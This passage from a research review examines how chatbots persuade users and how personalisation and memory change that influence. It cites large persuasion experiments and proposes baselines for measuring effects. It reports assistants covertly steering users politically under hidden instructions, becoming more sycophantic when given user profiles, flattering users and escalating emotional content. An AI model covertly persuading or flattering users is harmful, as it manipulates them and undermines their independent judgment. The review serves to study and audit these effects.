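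Users who had the covert version rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Outside auditors could regularly put the same questions to an assistant and check whether its answers become more political, using its earlier answers as the baseline. Like an audit of feeds, this would measure only exposure.

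### How much personalisation adds to persuasion

The largest set of experiments on this question, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured persuasion with and without information about the user. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They told the model to persuade the person in most conversations, and measured the effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

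The researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments. The simplest added the person's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, to the model's instructions. Another trained models further on conversations that included people's opinions and details such as their age, gender and party. The third used a separate model to choose the most persuasive of several replies, given the same information. On average, personalisation moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. None of the methods added more than 1 point.

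The total effects were much larger. Conversations moved opinions by 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when it was told to supply facts and evidence. If a conversation without user data moves someone by 8.3 points and a personalised one moves them by 8.7, comparing the two would show an effect of 0.4 points and subtract the other 8.3, or about 95% of the total. Comparing different models would reveal more. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart, about eight times the effect of personalisation.

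The baseline in these experiments still allowed some tailoring, because the model could respond to what people wrote. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions by 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. A conversation is longer than the message and contains more facts, so tailoring may account for only part of the difference.

A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, roughly four times the effect of eight weeks of covert arguments. The comparison is loose because the issues, models and countries differed, but it suggests that timing alone doesn't explain why the open conversation had a much larger effect.

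Other experiments have found larger effects of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. That figure compares GPT-4 using personal data with an unusual baseline, a human without personal data, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating an AI. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts this result with other large studies in which targeting individuals added little to a strong generic instruction.

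In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worst in both. If a mismatched profile puts people off, tests that compare it with the right profile will exaggerate what the right one adds, so researchers also need a group where the assistant has no profile.

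### When memory does change the answers

The small effects of memory in these trials may not hold for every assistant. In the studies by Bensal, Jain and their colleagues, stored notes or profiles made some models much more sycophantic. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested whether the extra text alone explains such an effect by comparing personal profiles with neutral text of similar length in a single model. It attributes the effect to the personal information. In such cases, an assistant's influence would depend on the information it has about the user, and a memory-off baseline could detect it.

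The trials on real people tested fairly mild kinds of memory. Akbulut and colleagues told their assistant to use what people had disclosed but not to speculate further about them. They also changed its instructions after a pilot in which it sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. A commercial assistant may draw its own inferences from months of conversations on many subjects.

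Memory could also strengthen a trait that an assistant shows to every user. Akbulut and colleagues note that an assistant that knows a user's view of the world could flatter them more effectively, and recommend testing memory and flattery together. Two sets of invented figures illustrate what such a test could find. They give people's average desire for AI companionship after a month, on a scale from 0 to 100.

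| Assistant | Memory off | Memory on, if memory adds nothing | Memory on, if it strengthens warmth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Warm | 36 | 36 | 44 |

If memory adds nothing, comparing the two warm versions shows no difference and misses the 6 points that warmth causes. If memory strengthens the effect of warmth, the warm version with memory exceeds the cold one by 14 points, but the same comparison shows only 8 of them and misses the 6 that need no memory. Testing memory only on the cold version would show no effect in either case, so a reassuring result from one assistant may not apply to a warmer one. Kirk's trial varied warmth and memory independently, which makes it possible to check whether memory strengthens the effect of warmth.

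Each kind of influence therefore needs a baseline that lacks its particular cause:

| Cause of the change | Baseline that would reveal it | What switching memory off would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored information about the user | The same assistant and instructions, without the information | The effect of the information |
| An instruction to personalise | The same assistant without the instruction | The effect, wrongly credited to memory, if the instruction disappears too |
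| Warmth or flattery towards everyone | The same model with less of that trait | Only what memory adds to the trait |
| A hidden instruction to promote one view | The same assistant without the instruction | Nothing, if all users get the same arguments |
| Confiding in an assistant | The same assistant used for other subjects | Only the effect of any extra confiding that memory encourages |
| Using an assistant at all | No assistant | Nothing, if people use it equally with memory on and off |

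A researcher who doesn't know the cause in advance could combine several of these baselines in one trial. Each participant would use the ordinary assistant with memory, the same assistant without memory, a less warm version, or no assistant. Outside researchers can build the less warm version only if they can alter the model, which is why Kirk and colleagues used one whose weights anyone can download. For a commercial assistant, they would need the company's help or have to rely on written instructions, which a user can more easily override.

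Kirk, Shi and Akbulut took their main measurements at the end of the period of use, so their trials can't show whether the changes lasted. Paid participants may also behave differently from ordinary users. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (*Long-term Measurements*, 2026) point out that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. If they hold back personal details, the chatbot's memory will contain less about them, and the trial will understate memory's effect on people who confide freely.
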